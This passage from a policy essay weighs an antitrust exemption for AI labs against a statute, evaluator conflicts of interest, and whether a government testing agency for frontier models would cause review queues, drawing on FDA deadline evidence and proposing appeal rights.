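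The magazine has a stronger case on Accenture, Anthropic's paid evaluator. The reported $200 million a year is only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so the company could survive losing the contract, though the team that does the work might not. A partnership the two companies announced in December 2025, which the magazine doesn't mention, may be a bigger conflict. Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help clients adopt it, so it could lose other business if it found Claude unsafe.

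Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That isn't enough, because an evaluator that hopes to renew its contract still has a reason to be lenient.

### An exempted agreement compared with a statute

Congress could exempt an agreement among the labs or impose the same limit on all of them by law.

| | Exempted agreement | Statute |
|---|---|---|
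| **Collusion risk** | Higher, because competitors meet to negotiate limits | Lower, because labs can obey without talking to each other |
| **Capture risk** | Labs write the terms, and a weak supervisor approves them | Labs lobby over the terms, which may be hard to repeal |
| **Speed** | Slow to authorise, then fast | Slow to pass, then fast if an agency can adjust the limits |
| **Accountability** | Customers lose antitrust claims and depend on the supervisor | Voters can blame Congress, and labs can challenge the agency in court |

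The usual argument for an agreement is that it would be faster than legislation. Amodei wrote in September that companies should work on voluntary standards in parallel with regulation because passing laws takes time. But a new antitrust exemption would also require a law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* notes that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Trump could veto an exemption as easily as a speed limit on AI development, so an agreement is much faster only if he sponsors it under section 708.

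Lawmakers of both parties might find an exemption easier to support because it doesn't force anyone to slow down. That is also its main weakness as a safety measure, since the most reckless lab can refuse to join.

A statute is better than an antitrust exemption for preventing collusion and ensuring accountability. The choice is closer on regulatory capture, because a bad agreement can expire in six months, while a bad statute may last for decades unless Congress gives it an expiry date too. An exemption might therefore be useful as a temporary measure until a statute takes effect. The exemption should end then, because labs have little need to agree on a pace once a law binds them all. Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Regulation could keep newcomers out while the exemption let existing labs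 stop competing.

### Whether a testing agency would become a queue

Sacks objected that a "DMV for AI" would keep models waiting in line. According to R&D World, the government already wants 30 days to look at frontier models before release, though the scheme is voluntary. That is about 60% of the median gap between a leading lab's releases, so a compulsory review of the same length could easily slow the industry down.

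Whether models queue for review depends largely on staffing. If five labs each released a model every 49 days, the agency would receive about 37 a year. A team that spent 30 days on each could review 12, so three teams would slowly fall behind and four would have time to spare. Congress could prevent a queue by funding the fourth team, but agencies often get new duties without the money for them.

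Evaluators could also start testing during training, so that much of the review is done before a model is ready to sell. This would work best for large labs that already have evaluators working inside them. Newcomers would have none, so the agency should keep a team free for first-time applicants.

Deadlines would help too, though they carry risks. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which in return has aimed to finish reviews by set dates. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the General Accounting Office. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI agency should be able to extend a deadline if it publishes a specific reason,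 such as a failed test.

Sacks could reply that any such agency will grow. The drafters of an executive order on voluntary testing addressed this concern by writing that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, according to Lawfare. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also warn against a new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. If automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, they would give labs incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. That would require less case-by-case approval, but someone would still have to measure whether research had crossed the threshold.

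The objection also applies to a private pause. Under an agreement among labs, a lab whose model fails a test must wait for an evaluator's permission to continue, and a newcomer may have to wait for an evaluator that its competitors hired. A public agency at least doesn't sell models that compete with the newcomer's.

Brivael Le Pogam, the startup founder who criticised Amodei's plan, says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. Hegseth's threat shows that this worry is realistic. An agency that can block a model should have to publish its reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal to a judge within days. The judge should be able to lift the block if the agency can't point to a failed test, but if the model did fail one, the block should stay in place during the appeal.
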